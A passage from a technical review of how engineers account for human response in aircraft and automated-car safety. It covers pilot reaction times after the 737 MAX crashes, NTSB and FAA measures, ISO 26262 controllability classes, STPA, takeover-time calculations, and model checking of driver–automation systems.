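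Official guidance has assumed much faster responses. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), another review for the FAA, quotes the agency's 2018 flight-test guide, which accepts a delay after an autopilot malfunction of 3 seconds during climb, cruise and descent, and 1 second from shortly after take-off until the flaps are retracted. These delays start when the pilot recognises the malfunction, so they are not directly comparable with the 8 to 11 seconds from the older studies. But excluding the 2 to 3 seconds for detection still leaves 6 to 8 seconds for deciding and starting to act.

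Chandra and colleagues describe an experiment with a fault more like the MCAS one. In a simulator of a small aircraft, 25 private and other non-airline pilots faced an autopilot fault that kept trimming the nose up. They took 10.5 seconds on average to respond, and only one responded within 3 seconds. They then took another 35 seconds on average to pull the circuit breaker that fixed the problem. Airline crews have more training and a second pilot, so they may well be faster.

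### When memorised procedures work

Boeing had some reason to rely on trained crews. Pilots can respond quickly and reliably to some emergencies, especially when one clear signal calls for one practised action. For example, an alert that another aircraft is dangerously close comes with an instruction to climb or descend. In early simulator studies that Cardosi and colleagues cite, pilots responded to such alerts in 1 to 7 seconds. In a later study, pilots averaged under 2 seconds, after a preliminary warning 40 seconds earlier and several alerts in the same session.

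Chandra and colleagues also describe an analysis of 107 pilot reports of emergencies and abnormal events. Pilots dealt well with the situations they had trained for, but training covered only a few of the situations that occurred. Only 25 reports described an event that the crew handled well overall.

A 1979 study of military pilots, which Chandra and colleagues summarise, helps to explain the difference. It divides malfunctions into those with clear, predictable cues, those with ambiguous or combined cues, and those that nobody foresaw. Pilots can memorise a response to the first kind, but for the others they have to work out what is happening. A runaway stabiliser on its own is a predictable malfunction, but the same movement is much more ambiguous when the stick shaker is also active and the instruments disagree.

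People also forget memorised procedures without practice. The military pilots in the 1979 study reviewed theirs at least three times a month and took a test at least once a month. According to a 2005 study, airline pilots reviewed theirs only before a proficiency check, usually every 6 or 12 months.

The 2005 study tested 16 Boeing 737 pilots without telling them that it was a memory test. The experimenter described the signs of five failures, including a runaway stabiliser, while each pilot sat in front of a poster of the cockpit. Pilots had trouble identifying the failure and choosing the procedure, and they added steps, left steps out or did them in the wrong order. The test may have made diagnosis unrealistically hard because a poster cannot reproduce a turning trim wheel or a heavy control column. It may also have been easier than a real emergency in other ways, since nobody's life was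 at risk and no alarms were sounding.

Shorter procedures are easier to remember. The FAA now advises at most three memorised steps, while one airline's runaway stabiliser checklist for an earlier 737 had ten. Crews can also use a printed quick-reference checklist. In one simulator study, crews who used one made fewer errors than crews working from memory but took longer, so a written checklist is more suitable when a failure leaves minutes to respond than when it leaves seconds.

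Even a prompt response may be too weak. In a 1986 study of warnings that an aircraft was about to hit the ground, pilots responded within about 5 seconds, but many raised the nose too slowly or too little to have survived.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019.

| Number | What the FAA should do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Require Boeing to consider all possible alerts wherever its 737 MAX safety assessments assumed an immediate, correct response, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
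| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified transport aircraft |
| A-19-12 | Tell other countries' regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to act on it |
| A-19-13 | Develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures |
| A-19-14 | Build those methods into its rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions it already permits |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for tools that help pilots to identify a failure and see what to do first |
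| A-19-16 | Require such tools on transport aircraft |

The last two address a problem that also contributed to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Blocked speed sensors produced a series of messages that did not help the crew identify the fault or find the right procedure.

An experiment described by Cardosi and colleagues suggests that better displays can help. During a descent, an automated system unexpectedly levelled off a simulated aircraft to stop it going too fast. Only 7 of 16 pilots worked out what had happened and slowed down, taking 18 seconds on average. When the display showed that the pilot's instruction conflicted with the automation, every pilot responded correctly. But it is much easier to build a display for one known conflict than one that can identify the main problem among many.

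A-19-13 raises the question of how well anyone can predict pilots' responses. The NTSB thought it likely that rigorous methods for assessing those responses already existed. Cardosi and colleagues found no valid method or source of data that could reliably predict how pilots behave in real operations. Both views may be partly right, because a manufacturer can test whether crews respond as expected to a particular set of alerts but can't yet calculate how often crews will respond wrongly in service.

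### What the FAA has done since

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, makes safety assessments more consistent across aircraft systems. It focuses on failures that stay hidden until a second failure makes them dangerous. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none from 2019. One is for guidance to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology. The guidance issued with the rule covers this, but requiring manufacturers to justify an assumption is weaker than giving them a method for testing it.

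The FAA has also changed what it expects manufacturers to disclose. A 2020 law requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice signed in March 2026, extends an interim policy for applying that law. Under the policy, manufacturers should tell the FAA about changes that could undermine a certification assumption, including one about human factors. If Boeing expanded a system like MCAS today, this policy should make the change harder to overlook. However, the notice is not legally binding by itself, and the FAA says it is still initiating the rulemaking that would implement the law.

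Guidance on pilots' reaction times would come closer to what the NTSB asked for. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on reaction times in failure scenarios by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether the FAA met that target, or whether the NTSB now considers A-19-13 and A-19-14 fulfilled.

The House Committee's staff wanted broader reform. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the 737 MAX complied with the regulations, and the staff argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". However, the regulations already required alerts to be understandable when several occur together. The NTSB identified a more specific weakness in the FAA's guidance, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly without clearly telling manufacturers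 to consider multiple alerts.

### Looking for errors before they happen

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a method of their own. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) comes from a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, whose members include Boeing, Embraer and Garmin. The method is optional and works as follows:

1. Specialists in human factors, flying, system design and safety state their assumptions about the aircraft and its crew.
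2. They break the crew's work into tasks.
3. They go through each task with a list of possible errors, such as leaving it out, doing it too late, using the wrong control or misreading a display.
4. They describe what would happen if nothing prevented or corrected the error, and rate the severity.
5. They identify features that would block the error, help the crew to correct it or limit its effects.
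6. They rate the severity again with those features in place.

Suppose a pilot enters the wrong heading after take-off in a mountainous area. With no safeguards, the aircraft might hit a mountain, which the analysts would rate as catastrophic. They might reduce the rating to major if the other pilot is likely to spot the mistake and a terrain warning would still give the crew time to turn away if neither pilot noticed.

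For errors in normal operation, GAMA treats a final rating of major or lower as acceptable. If the rating is still hazardous or catastrophic, the manufacturer must improve the design. A manufacturer that has tried every practicable safeguard can instead argue that features such as a guard over a switch make the error too unlikely to expect in service. This argument rests on judgement, because GAMA says no validated method can reliably predict the probability of an error.

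Unlike testing alone, the method lets analysts consider errors that are too rare to appear in a simulator, while the design is still easy to change. It also requires them to write down how they expect the crew to perceive, decide and respond, so others can challenge those expectations.

But the GAMA method offers less help with the kind of problem that MCAS created. When a crew makes an error while responding to a failure, GAMA sets no acceptable severity, because the failure may already be severe. The manufacturer still has to show that its design gives pilots the information they need and minimises errors, but the method does not clearly define when the design is good enough.

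GAMA also recommends considering one error at a time, but two actions that look manageable separately can be fatal in sequence. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew only partly countered the first movement, and the trim later came back on while the aircraft was still out of balance.

Some of the safeguards may also fail together. The method can count a second pilot as protection against the first pilot's mistake, but both pilots hear the same alarms and may reach the same wrong diagnosis. The method also assumes a qualified, rested crew trained to use the equipment, an assumption that fits poorly when pilots do not know that a system exists.

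### Choosing the pilots for a test

A test can check some of these judgements, but its results depend on who takes part. Cardosi and colleagues warn that professional test pilots are not the best guide to how airline pilots behave, because experts diagnose and solve problems differently from less experienced people. A test pilot who helped design a system also knows what it might do wrong.

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends excluding test pilots who helped develop the design or plan the test. It describes airline and other working pilots as the closest match to the eventual users. The test group should include some pilots near the minimum number of flying hours for the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000 hours. Their training before the test should not emphasize a particular alert, because they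 may then expect it.

GAMA suggests three to five crews for a certification test. A test that small can reveal a common problem but provides little evidence about rare ones. If one crew in ten would choose the wrong procedure, there is a 59% chance that none of five crews would make that error. Even if all five respond correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Such a test cannot support a claim that pilots will almost always respond correctly. Cardosi and colleagues also advise treating simulator performance as a best case.

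More varied crews make a test more realistic but harder to interpret. US law now requires the FAA's operational evaluations of new aircraft to include airline pilots with different levels of experience and pilots from foreign airlines. Several FAA staff interviewed by Cardosi and colleagues were wary of including foreign pilots, because the FAA does not control their training and would not know how to interpret a failure. Cardosi and colleagues add that greater variation means more pilots are needed to find a reliable pattern. But the 737 MAX was sold worldwide, and both of the aircraft that crashed belonged to airlines outside the United States, so testing more crews is a better response than leaving foreign pilots out.

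## Deriving requirements from a model of the human

Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond promptly lowered the reliability it had to demonstrate for MCAS. Car manufacturers also base engineering requirements on how drivers will respond, but their main safety standard makes this explicit by requiring them to estimate what share of drivers could cope with each fault. Engineers can also derive requirements from what a driver might wrongly believe, or from how the time a driver needs to respond compares with the time available.

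### Controllability classes

That standard, ISO 26262, rates each hazardous event for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) quotes the standard's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved". These people can include passengers and pedestrians as well as the driver.

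The standard's main table describes the classes only in words, but its guidance adds percentages:

| Class | Description | Share of drivers who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the parts that prevent the event. Adding the numbers in the ratings gives the same level as the standard's table. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, while lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

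Suppose a fault stops a car from handling blocked lanes by itself, but the car still issues a transition demand. Engineers rate the event S3 (possibly fatal) and E3 (medium probability). If their model of the driver predicts that 99.7% of drivers will respond in time, the event is C1 and the result is ASIL A. If it predicts 98.7%, the event is C2 and the result is ASIL B, which requires engineers to build the system more carefully.

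That percentage point might consist of people who are asleep, and whether they count is debatable. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), controllability refers to an average driver in suitable condition. It predicts that ratings will rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person may be unable to control the car at all. Brewer and colleagues use C3 only for Levels 4 and 5, where the vehicle may have no steering wheel or pedals. C3 is the safer choice for a fallback user too, but a manufacturer then gets no credit for a better alert.

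Controllability can also determine how large a machine's faults may be. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) gives the example of a rule that a car's acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than 1 second. Software compares the engine's estimated output with the driver's demand and limits the engine if the two diverge. A fault at this limit would add about 5 km/h, which the driver can correct by lifting their foot off the accelerator or braking.

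Such rules rest on assumptions that automation weakens. Monkhouse lists three: the driver is always in control and responsible, the driver is part of the control loop and therefore aware of the surroundings, and a faulty system can safely switch itself off. None of these holds for a fallback user who is reading. Even a simple assistance feature can undermine an earlier rating of a different system. For example, engineers may have rated a loss of power steering as controllable, but Monkhouse points out that a driver who needs lane-keeping assistance has probably already lost awareness of the situation.

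### How many drivers a test needs

ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), guidance from the European car industry, allows manufacturers to support a controllability rating with a panel of experts, a test with ordinary drivers or a recommendation from the development team. Only the test measures how drivers respond, and the number of drivers tested limits what it can show.

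If a share *p* of drivers can control an event, the chance that *n* independent drivers all succeed is *p*ⁿ. A test without failures therefore supports a controllability of at least *p*, at 95% confidence, if *p*ⁿ is no more than 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*

| Controllability to support | Drivers needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Engineers commonly accept 20 successes in 20 trials as evidence for C2, but this result supports a controllability of only about 85%, which is below the 90% boundary. The test is also hard to pass, because even if 95% of drivers could control the event, which is well within C2, at least one of the 20 drivers would fail in 64% of tests.

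The boundary for C1 is far more demanding. Even if 99.5% of drivers could control the event, a test of 299 drivers would include at least one failure 78% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the number of drivers needed to about 470. Few manufacturers would repeat such a test for every version of a system, so manufacturers usually rely on expert judgement to separate C1 from C2. Monkhouse considers this workable for an industry whose products changed slowly and whose controls stayed much the same for a century. Expert judgement is less reliable for a new kind of automation, because experts have little experience of how drivers use it.

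Larger projects provide less evidence of controllability than their size suggests. EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) came out of L3Pilot, a European project in which more than 750 people tested 70 vehicles. If 750 people had each faced the same failure once and coped, the result would support a controllability of 99.6%. Testing 75 people ten times each would support a much lower figure, because each person's responses would be similar and the later failures would no longer surprise them.

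### What the driver believes

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for the reasons drivers fail, which a percentage alone does not explain. STPA treats a system as a set of controllers, each of which acts on a process and receives feedback from it. A controller may be software or a person, and it chooses actions based on its internal model of the process. In STPA, a hazard arises when a controller takes an unsafe action or fails to take a necessary one.

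Whether an action is safe depends on the context. Brewer and colleagues give the example of a command to switch off automated steering. Its context includes whether the driver asked for it, whether the driver is attentive and whether another system asked for it. If each has two possible values, there are eight contexts. The analysts check each context against six ways a command can be unsafe, making 48 checks. They might find that switching off is unsafe if another system asks for it while the driver is inattentive. The automation would then be required to keep steering until the driver has taken over.

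For a human controller, the analyst also asks what belief would make an unsafe action seem sensible. These examples apply the method to the blocked lane:

| What the driver does | Belief | How the belief goes wrong | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the lorry but does not brake | The car will stop by itself | Missing feedback: the display shows "active" although the sensors have missed the lorry | Show which vehicles ahead the car has detected |
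| Responds too late | This is a routine handover | Ambiguous feedback: the same chime announces motorway exits | Use a different sound for emergencies |
| Steers into a car alongside | The next lane is free | Outdated belief: the driver last checked the mirror 5 seconds ago | Warn of vehicles alongside during a takeover |
| Lets go of the wheel after the swerve | The automation is on again | Wrong expectation: the driver's previous car resumed by itself | Signal clearly that the automation is still off |

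*Considering human/machine interactions* describes the risk behind the last example, which is that someone who rents or borrows a car may understand how it differs from their own and still fall back on old habits.

An accident can also happen when the driver and the automation each act reasonably in isolation. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes failures in which the two make conflicting decisions because they have inconsistent pictures of the situation. For example, a driver might steer left around the lorry while the car, which has detected a motorcycle there, steers back. To find such conflicts, Monkhouse's version of STPA begins by listing the driving skills a feature needs and dividing responsibility for them between the driver and the automation.

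*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) uses the first step of STPA to identify the hazards for ISO 26262's risk ratings, and later steps to derive the detailed requirements. But STPA does not estimate how often a driver will hold a wrong belief, and analysts may overlook beliefs that seem strange to people who know the system well.

### Time required and time available

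Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task. It developed largely in the nuclear industry, where operators may have a limited time to respond to an alarm. One common approach calculates how often the time required, *R*, exceeds the time available, *A*. If both are lognormal and independent, with standard deviations *σ*ᴿ and *σ*ᴬ on the logarithmic scale, then

*P*(too late) = Φ(−ln(median *A* / median *R*) / √(*σ*ᴿ² + *σ*ᴬ²))

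where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the takeover times from the lorry example, about 0.3% of responses are too late if *A* is always 10 seconds. If *A* has a median of 10 seconds but varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, for instance because rain shortens the range of the sensors, about 0.9% are too late. An analysis that used only the typical time available would underestimate late responses by a factor of three.

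The same comparison works for remote operators, whose response time also depends on how a company runs its fleet. *Operational safety hazard identification methodology for automated driving systems fleets* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) points out that the safety of driverless ride services depends on more than the vehicle's performance. *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) uses event sequence diagrams, which follow an incident through each safeguard in turn, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. It treats the fleet's operations centre as one of the safeguards.

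Suppose a driverless taxi stops behind a broken-down lorry and asks a remote assistant for help. The company wants an answer within 2 minutes, and the assistant needs 1 minute to understand the scene and reply, so the request can wait for at most 1 minute. The assistant serves 20 taxis. Each asks for help every 2 hours on average, and each request takes 2 minutes to handle on average, including the follow-up. With these invented numbers, a standard queueing formula gives an assistant who is busy a third of the time, with 24% of requests waiting more than 1 minute. If two assistants share the queue, this falls to 2%.

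The resulting requirement is about staffing, and improving the assistant's screen would not replace it. It assumes that requests arrive independently, which would not hold if a flood or network fault stopped many taxis at once. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and Ramos, 2024), a larger study by the same research group, also leads to requirements for the fleet operator. According to UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute, the study identified 20 hazard scenarios and gave fleet operators responsibilities including training, working conditions and vehicle connectivity.

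### Requirements for the blocked lane

In the lorry example, a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 75 m to stop under hard braking. To give the driver a full 10 seconds to make a first input, it must therefore issue the demand 375 m before the lorry. About 0.3% of responsive drivers will still be late. Suppose that a further 1% of drivers do not respond at all, because they are asleep or ill, for example. With *q* for this share, the total failure rate is

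*P*(failure) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *P*(too late)

or about 1.3%. The table shows how the failure rate changes with the time limit.

| Time limit for the first input | Distance at which the demand must come | Responsive drivers who are late | All drivers who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 s | 300 m | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 s | 375 m | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 15 s | 525 m | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 20 s | 675 m | 0.002% | 1.002% |

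No warning, however early, brings the failure rate below 1%. The benefit of a longer warning is also smaller than it appears in the table, because drivers with more time tend to take longer. If the manufacturer wants fewer than 1 demand in 10,000 to end in a collision because nobody acted, the car must have a minimal risk manoeuvre that succeeds in at least 99.3% of the cases in which the driver fails to respond in time.

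The requirements must also specify when the car starts the manoeuvre. If it waits 10 seconds, it must brake at 6 m/s². If it starts after 7.5 seconds, it can brake at 3 m/s², but it will intervene after 2.4% of demands instead of 1.3%, sometimes just before the driver would have acted. Gentler braking gives the traffic behind more time to react, so the requirements below use 7.5 seconds. The distances include no safety margin, but a real specification would add one.

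| | Requirement | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At speeds up to 108 km/h, the car shall issue a transition demand at least 375 m before a blocked lane | The sensors recognise a stationary lorry at that distance; the road allows braking at 6 m/s² |
| 2 | The demand shall include sound or vibration | Drivers can hear or feel it; responsive drivers have the takeover times in the example |
| 3 | The automation shall keep control until the driver makes a deliberate input | The car can distinguish a deliberate input from a knock on the wheel |
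| 4 | If there is no such input within 7.5 s, the car shall brake at 3 m/s² and stop in its lane with its hazard lights on | At most 1% of drivers do not respond; following traffic can avoid the car |
| 5 | This manoeuvre shall prevent a collision in at least 99.3% of cases in which the driver has not responded within 10 s | The fault that led to the demand does not also disable the manoeuvre |

A test checklist in *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) covers the third and fourth requirements. The car should keep driving until the driver can regain control, and it should perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not take over.

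The fifth requirement needs its own evidence. Showing a success rate of 99.3% at 95% confidence takes about 430 trials without a failure, and results from a dry road are weak evidence of performance on a wet one. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes that manufacturers of driverless vehicles report the lower confidence bound of the success rate separately for each type of fault and set of driving conditions. It also proposes comparing what a fallback can do by design with what it can achieve in tests. For instance, if the hard shoulder is blocked, a car designed to pull onto it can only stop in its lane. The manufacturer should then qualify its claim, test further or restrict where the system operates.

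The 1.3% failure rate includes only drivers who do not respond in time. If 1% of the drivers who do respond in time brake too gently or swerve into another car, the failure rate rises to about 2.3%. The minimal risk manoeuvre does not help these drivers, because the system has already handed them control under the third requirement.

The 1% share of drivers who do not respond is the most important number in the calculation and the hardest to measure. Volunteers in a simulator know that someone is watching them and rarely fall asleep. Even if 1% of them did, a test with 20 people would have only an 18% chance of including at least one such person. A manufacturer would need recordings from everyday driving to estimate this share.

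### When failures and inattention coincide

In a silent failure, harm requires both that the automation misses the hazard and that the driver does too. It is tempting to multiply the two probabilities. If the automation misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and drivers are inattentive 5% of the time, the result is 1 in 20,000. This is right only if the two are independent, and anything that affects both the automation and the driver can make them coincide more often. In this invented example, both perform worse at night:

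| | Share of hazards | Automation misses the hazard | Driver is inattentive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 0.025% | 2% | 0.0005% |
| Night | 20% | 0.4% | 17% | 0.068% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.014% |

The automation and the driver fail independently within each row, and their average failure probabilities are still 0.1% and 5%. Yet the two fail together about 1 time in 7,000, nearly three times as often as the product of the averages. An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can be sure only that the joint probability is at most the smaller average, 1 in 1,000.

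Reliable automation can make drivers less attentive. Suppose an update reduces missed hazards from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and over the following months inattention rises from 5% to 30%. Harm then falls by only 40%, although the automation has become ten times as reliable. If inattention rose to 50%, the update would not reduce harm at all.

*Considering human/machine interactions* applies this argument to safety drivers, who supervise automated cars during road tests. The less often they have to intervene, the harder it is for them to stay vigilant, to recognise a real hazard among likely false alarms and to respond well. Engineers also fix the problems that safety drivers report, so those that remain are increasingly the ones that drivers find hard to notice. A driver's success rate in early tests may therefore overestimate how well they will do with later versions, even if they are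 just as attentive.

Dependence also affects the minimal risk manoeuvre. If 5% of demands result from a sensor fault that also prevents the car from stopping safely, the manoeuvre fails at least 5% of the time when the driver fails to respond. These failures alone cause about 6 collisions per 10,000 demands, six times the target. To satisfy the fifth requirement, the car might need a separate sensor and brake controller for the manoeuvre.

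### Checking the assumptions in service

The 2009 code of practice covers development only up to the start of production, but drivers continue to adapt after that. *Considering human/machine interactions* warns that models of driver behaviour may become outdated as people get used to automation. Burton and McDermid want manufacturers to keep monitoring their systems for gaps between what they predicted and what happens.

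This is possible only if someone has written the predictions down. In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) suggest viewing a model of behaviour as a record of assumptions about the user. No research showed how terrain and time at the wheel combine to cause fatigue, so they tried several formulas instead of presenting one as fact. A useful record would also give the evidence for each assumption, the requirements that depend on it and the observation that would disprove it.

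The manufacturer could use the cars' logs to check the assumption that at most 1% of drivers do not respond. In 1,000 takeover demands, it would expect at most about 10 without a response. If the true rate were 1%, 20 or more would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000 such batches, so 20 would be a reasonable trigger for action. But if the true rate had doubled to 2%, a batch of 1,000 demands would reach the trigger only about half the time. To detect such a change sooner, the manufacturer would need either more cars reporting or a lower trigger, which would produce more false alarms.

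The record should also state what the manufacturer will do if an assumption fails. If too many drivers do not respond, the manufacturer could start the minimal risk manoeuvre earlier, improve its success rate or stop offering the system at night. If drivers still respond but are getting slower, the manufacturer could issue the demand earlier or forbid handheld devices.

Companies that employ the people who take over control can monitor more than response times, because they also control training and working hours. Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, analyse how safety drivers and remote operators interact with heavy automated vehicles and use the analysis to derive safety metrics for those vehicles.

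Logs of transition demands cannot show silent failures, because a car that never detects a lorry issues no demand. To find these failures, a manufacturer has to look for indirect signs, such as a driver suddenly braking hard while the automation is maintaining its speed. Even these signs are missing when the driver was inattentive and the lorry happened to move out of the way.

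## Proving properties of a system that includes a person

Testing covers only situations that someone thought to test or happened to encounter. Engineers can also try to prove that a design meets a requirement in every situation that a mathematical model allows. This has worked well for computer hardware, but for a takeover the model has to include the driver. Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that modelling an operator takes far more work than modelling a machine, which engineers design themselves. Safety analyses have traditionally counted the operator only as someone who reduces hazards, without modelling how they might fail.

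### How model checking works

Model checking automates such proofs. The analyst describes the system as a set of states and the possible transitions between them, then writes down a property that should always hold. Software searches every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the software produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to the violation.

A hypothetical car issues a transition demand and switches its automation off 10 seconds later, whatever the driver is doing. The property to check is that the automation is never off while the driver is busy with something else.

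| State | Automation | Demand issued | Driver | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | On | No | Busy | B |
| B | On | Yes | Busy | C or D |
| C | On | Yes | Ready | E |
| D | Off | Yes | Busy | None: violates the property |
| E | Off | Yes | Ready | None |

The search finds the path A, B, D. If the designer keeps the automation on until the driver is ready, the car can no longer reach state D and the property holds. But the car could then stay in state B forever, violating another sensible property, that every demand ends with the driver in control or the car stopped. Adding a minimal risk manoeuvre solves that problem.

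Each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states in a model, so 30 variables can produce about a billion. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) describes this "state explosion" as one of the main limits of model checking. Speeds and distances are also difficult to model, because traditional model checking needs quantities that change in steps. Simulation can handle much larger systems, but it rarely covers every possibility.

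### Ways to represent the driver

The driver in the example is either busy or ready. Analysts have developed several richer models:

| Model of the person | What the person may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task model | Follow a procedure, with a limited number of errors | Omits errors beyond the limit |
| Unrestricted opponent | Anything the controls allow | There may be no safe design |
| Probabilistic process | Change state at given average rates | The rates may be wrong |
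| Machine learned from a simulation | Whatever the simulated person did | The simulation may not resemble real people |

A task model divides a job into activities and actions, with rules for when each can begin. Bolton and colleagues describe one of a driver with simple cruise control, on a road where traffic merges before a set of lights. The property was that the car is never at the junction and still moving while the light is red. The model checker found this counterexample:

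1. The driver reaches the desired speed and switches on cruise control.
2. The driver accelerates to get ahead of a merging car and stays at the higher speed.
3. The light turns red, and the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator.
4. The car slows to the cruise speed, holds it and fails to stop at the junction.

The driver behaves normally throughout this counterexample. It is a possibility to design against, but it doesn't show how often this would happen, because a real driver might well notice and brake.

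Software can also insert errors into a task model, up to a limit the analyst sets. If a task has 10 actions and the person might leave out or repeat any of them, there are 21 versions of the task with at most one error, 201 with at most two and 59,049 with no limit. A search that allows two errors can find dangerous combinations that an analyst would miss by considering one error at a time, as the aircraft manufacturers' method recommends. It doesn't show whether the system is safe when the person makes more than two errors.

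Some models generate errors from a simplified account of how people think. Bolton and colleagues describe one in which a person at a cash machine mainly wants cash and may leave once they have it. The analysis showed that the person could forget their card, although nobody had put that error into the model. Returning the card before the cash solved the problem. A driver who has steered around a lorry might similarly relax before checking whether the automation is back on.

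The most cautious approach is to treat the driver as an opponent who may do anything at any time. A proof then needs no facts about human behaviour. In the lorry example, if the opponent never responds, the car starts braking by itself after 7.5 seconds and stops in time. But the opponent could also turn the wheel after 7 seconds and then do nothing. The turn counts as a deliberate input, so the automation would hand over control before it started braking, and the car would hit the lorry.

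If the car could brake by itself after the takeover, that move would fail, but the opponent could still swerve into a vehicle alongside. This exercise shows which parts of a takeover depend on the driver. Until the driver's first input, the car can be safe whatever the driver does, provided its sensors and brakes work. After that, safety depends on the driver unless the car can overrule them.

An analyst can also leave only the unknown parts of a model unrestricted. Shaikh and Krishnan did this with the fatigue formulas mentioned earlier, in a model of a convoy with adaptive cruise control. If the vehicles keep a safe distance under every formula, the analyst does not need to know which one is right, as long as one of them is. Their tool can prove that a design is unsafe, but it searches only a set number of steps ahead, so it cannot rule out violations after that.

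### A driver whose attention comes and goes

A probabilistic model can show how often something happens as well as whether it can happen. One common type is the continuous-time Markov chain, in which each transition has an average rate. What happens next depends only on the current state, regardless of how long the system has been in it.

Suppose a driver's attention lapses once per 10 minutes of attentive driving, on average, and an alert restores it in 10 seconds on average. Let *p* be the share of time that the driver is inattentive. In the long run, lapses and recoveries must be equally frequent:

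(1 − *p*) / 600 = *p* / 10

This gives *p* = 10/610, or 1.6%. If recovery takes 30 seconds on average, *p* = 30/630, or 4.8%. The same equation can produce a requirement. To keep the driver inattentive for no more than 2% of the time, the alert must restore attention within about 12 seconds on average.

Analysts can also give each state a running score, which they call a reward even when it measures something bad. The next table compares two invented alerts over a four-hour drive, assuming each alert continues until the driver is attentive again.

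| Alert | Mean recovery | Nuisance per second | Time inattentive | Total nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 10 s | 5 | 236 s | 1,180 |
| Gentle | 30 s | 1 | 686 s | 686 |

Neither alert is better on both measures. A design is Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves one measure without making another worse, so both alerts are Pareto-optimal if they are the only options.

The average share of inattentive time does not determine how long individual lapses last. In this chain, recovery times follow an exponential distribution, so 5% of lapses last more than 30 seconds. If recovery times were lognormal, with the same mean of 10 seconds and the 0.5 standard deviation from the lorry example, only 0.7% would last that long. The driver would still be inattentive 1.6% of the time, but if the car had to stop whenever a lapse reached 30 seconds, the chain would predict about seven times as many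 stops as the lognormal model. A modeller can approximate other distributions by dividing recovery into several stages, though this adds states to the chain.

### Safe-SCAD's search for a controller

Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, used a larger chain of this kind to design software that decides when to alert a driver. The work was part of Safe-SCAD, a project on shared control. The design works as follows:

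1. The software combines predictions from DeepTake, the neural network described earlier, with the car's speed to rate the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive.
2. Each state of the chain records this rating, which of two alerts are on, which of two speeds the car is using and whether the controller is currently active. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 states.
3. The driver moves between the three levels at rates that depend on the alerts and the speed.
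4. If the driver is attentive, the controller turns off the alerts and returns to normal speed. Otherwise, it chooses one of eight combinations of alerts and speed. A timer makes it choose again if the driver does not become fully attentive.
5. Rewards measure nuisance, which depends on the alerts, progress, which depends on the speed, and risk, which depends on both the driver's level and the speed.

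The driver can be semi-attentive or inattentive under each of the eight combinations, which gives 16 situations. A controller specifies one of eight options for each situation, so there are 8¹⁶ possible controllers, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Checking them all at one per millisecond would take nearly 9,000 years.

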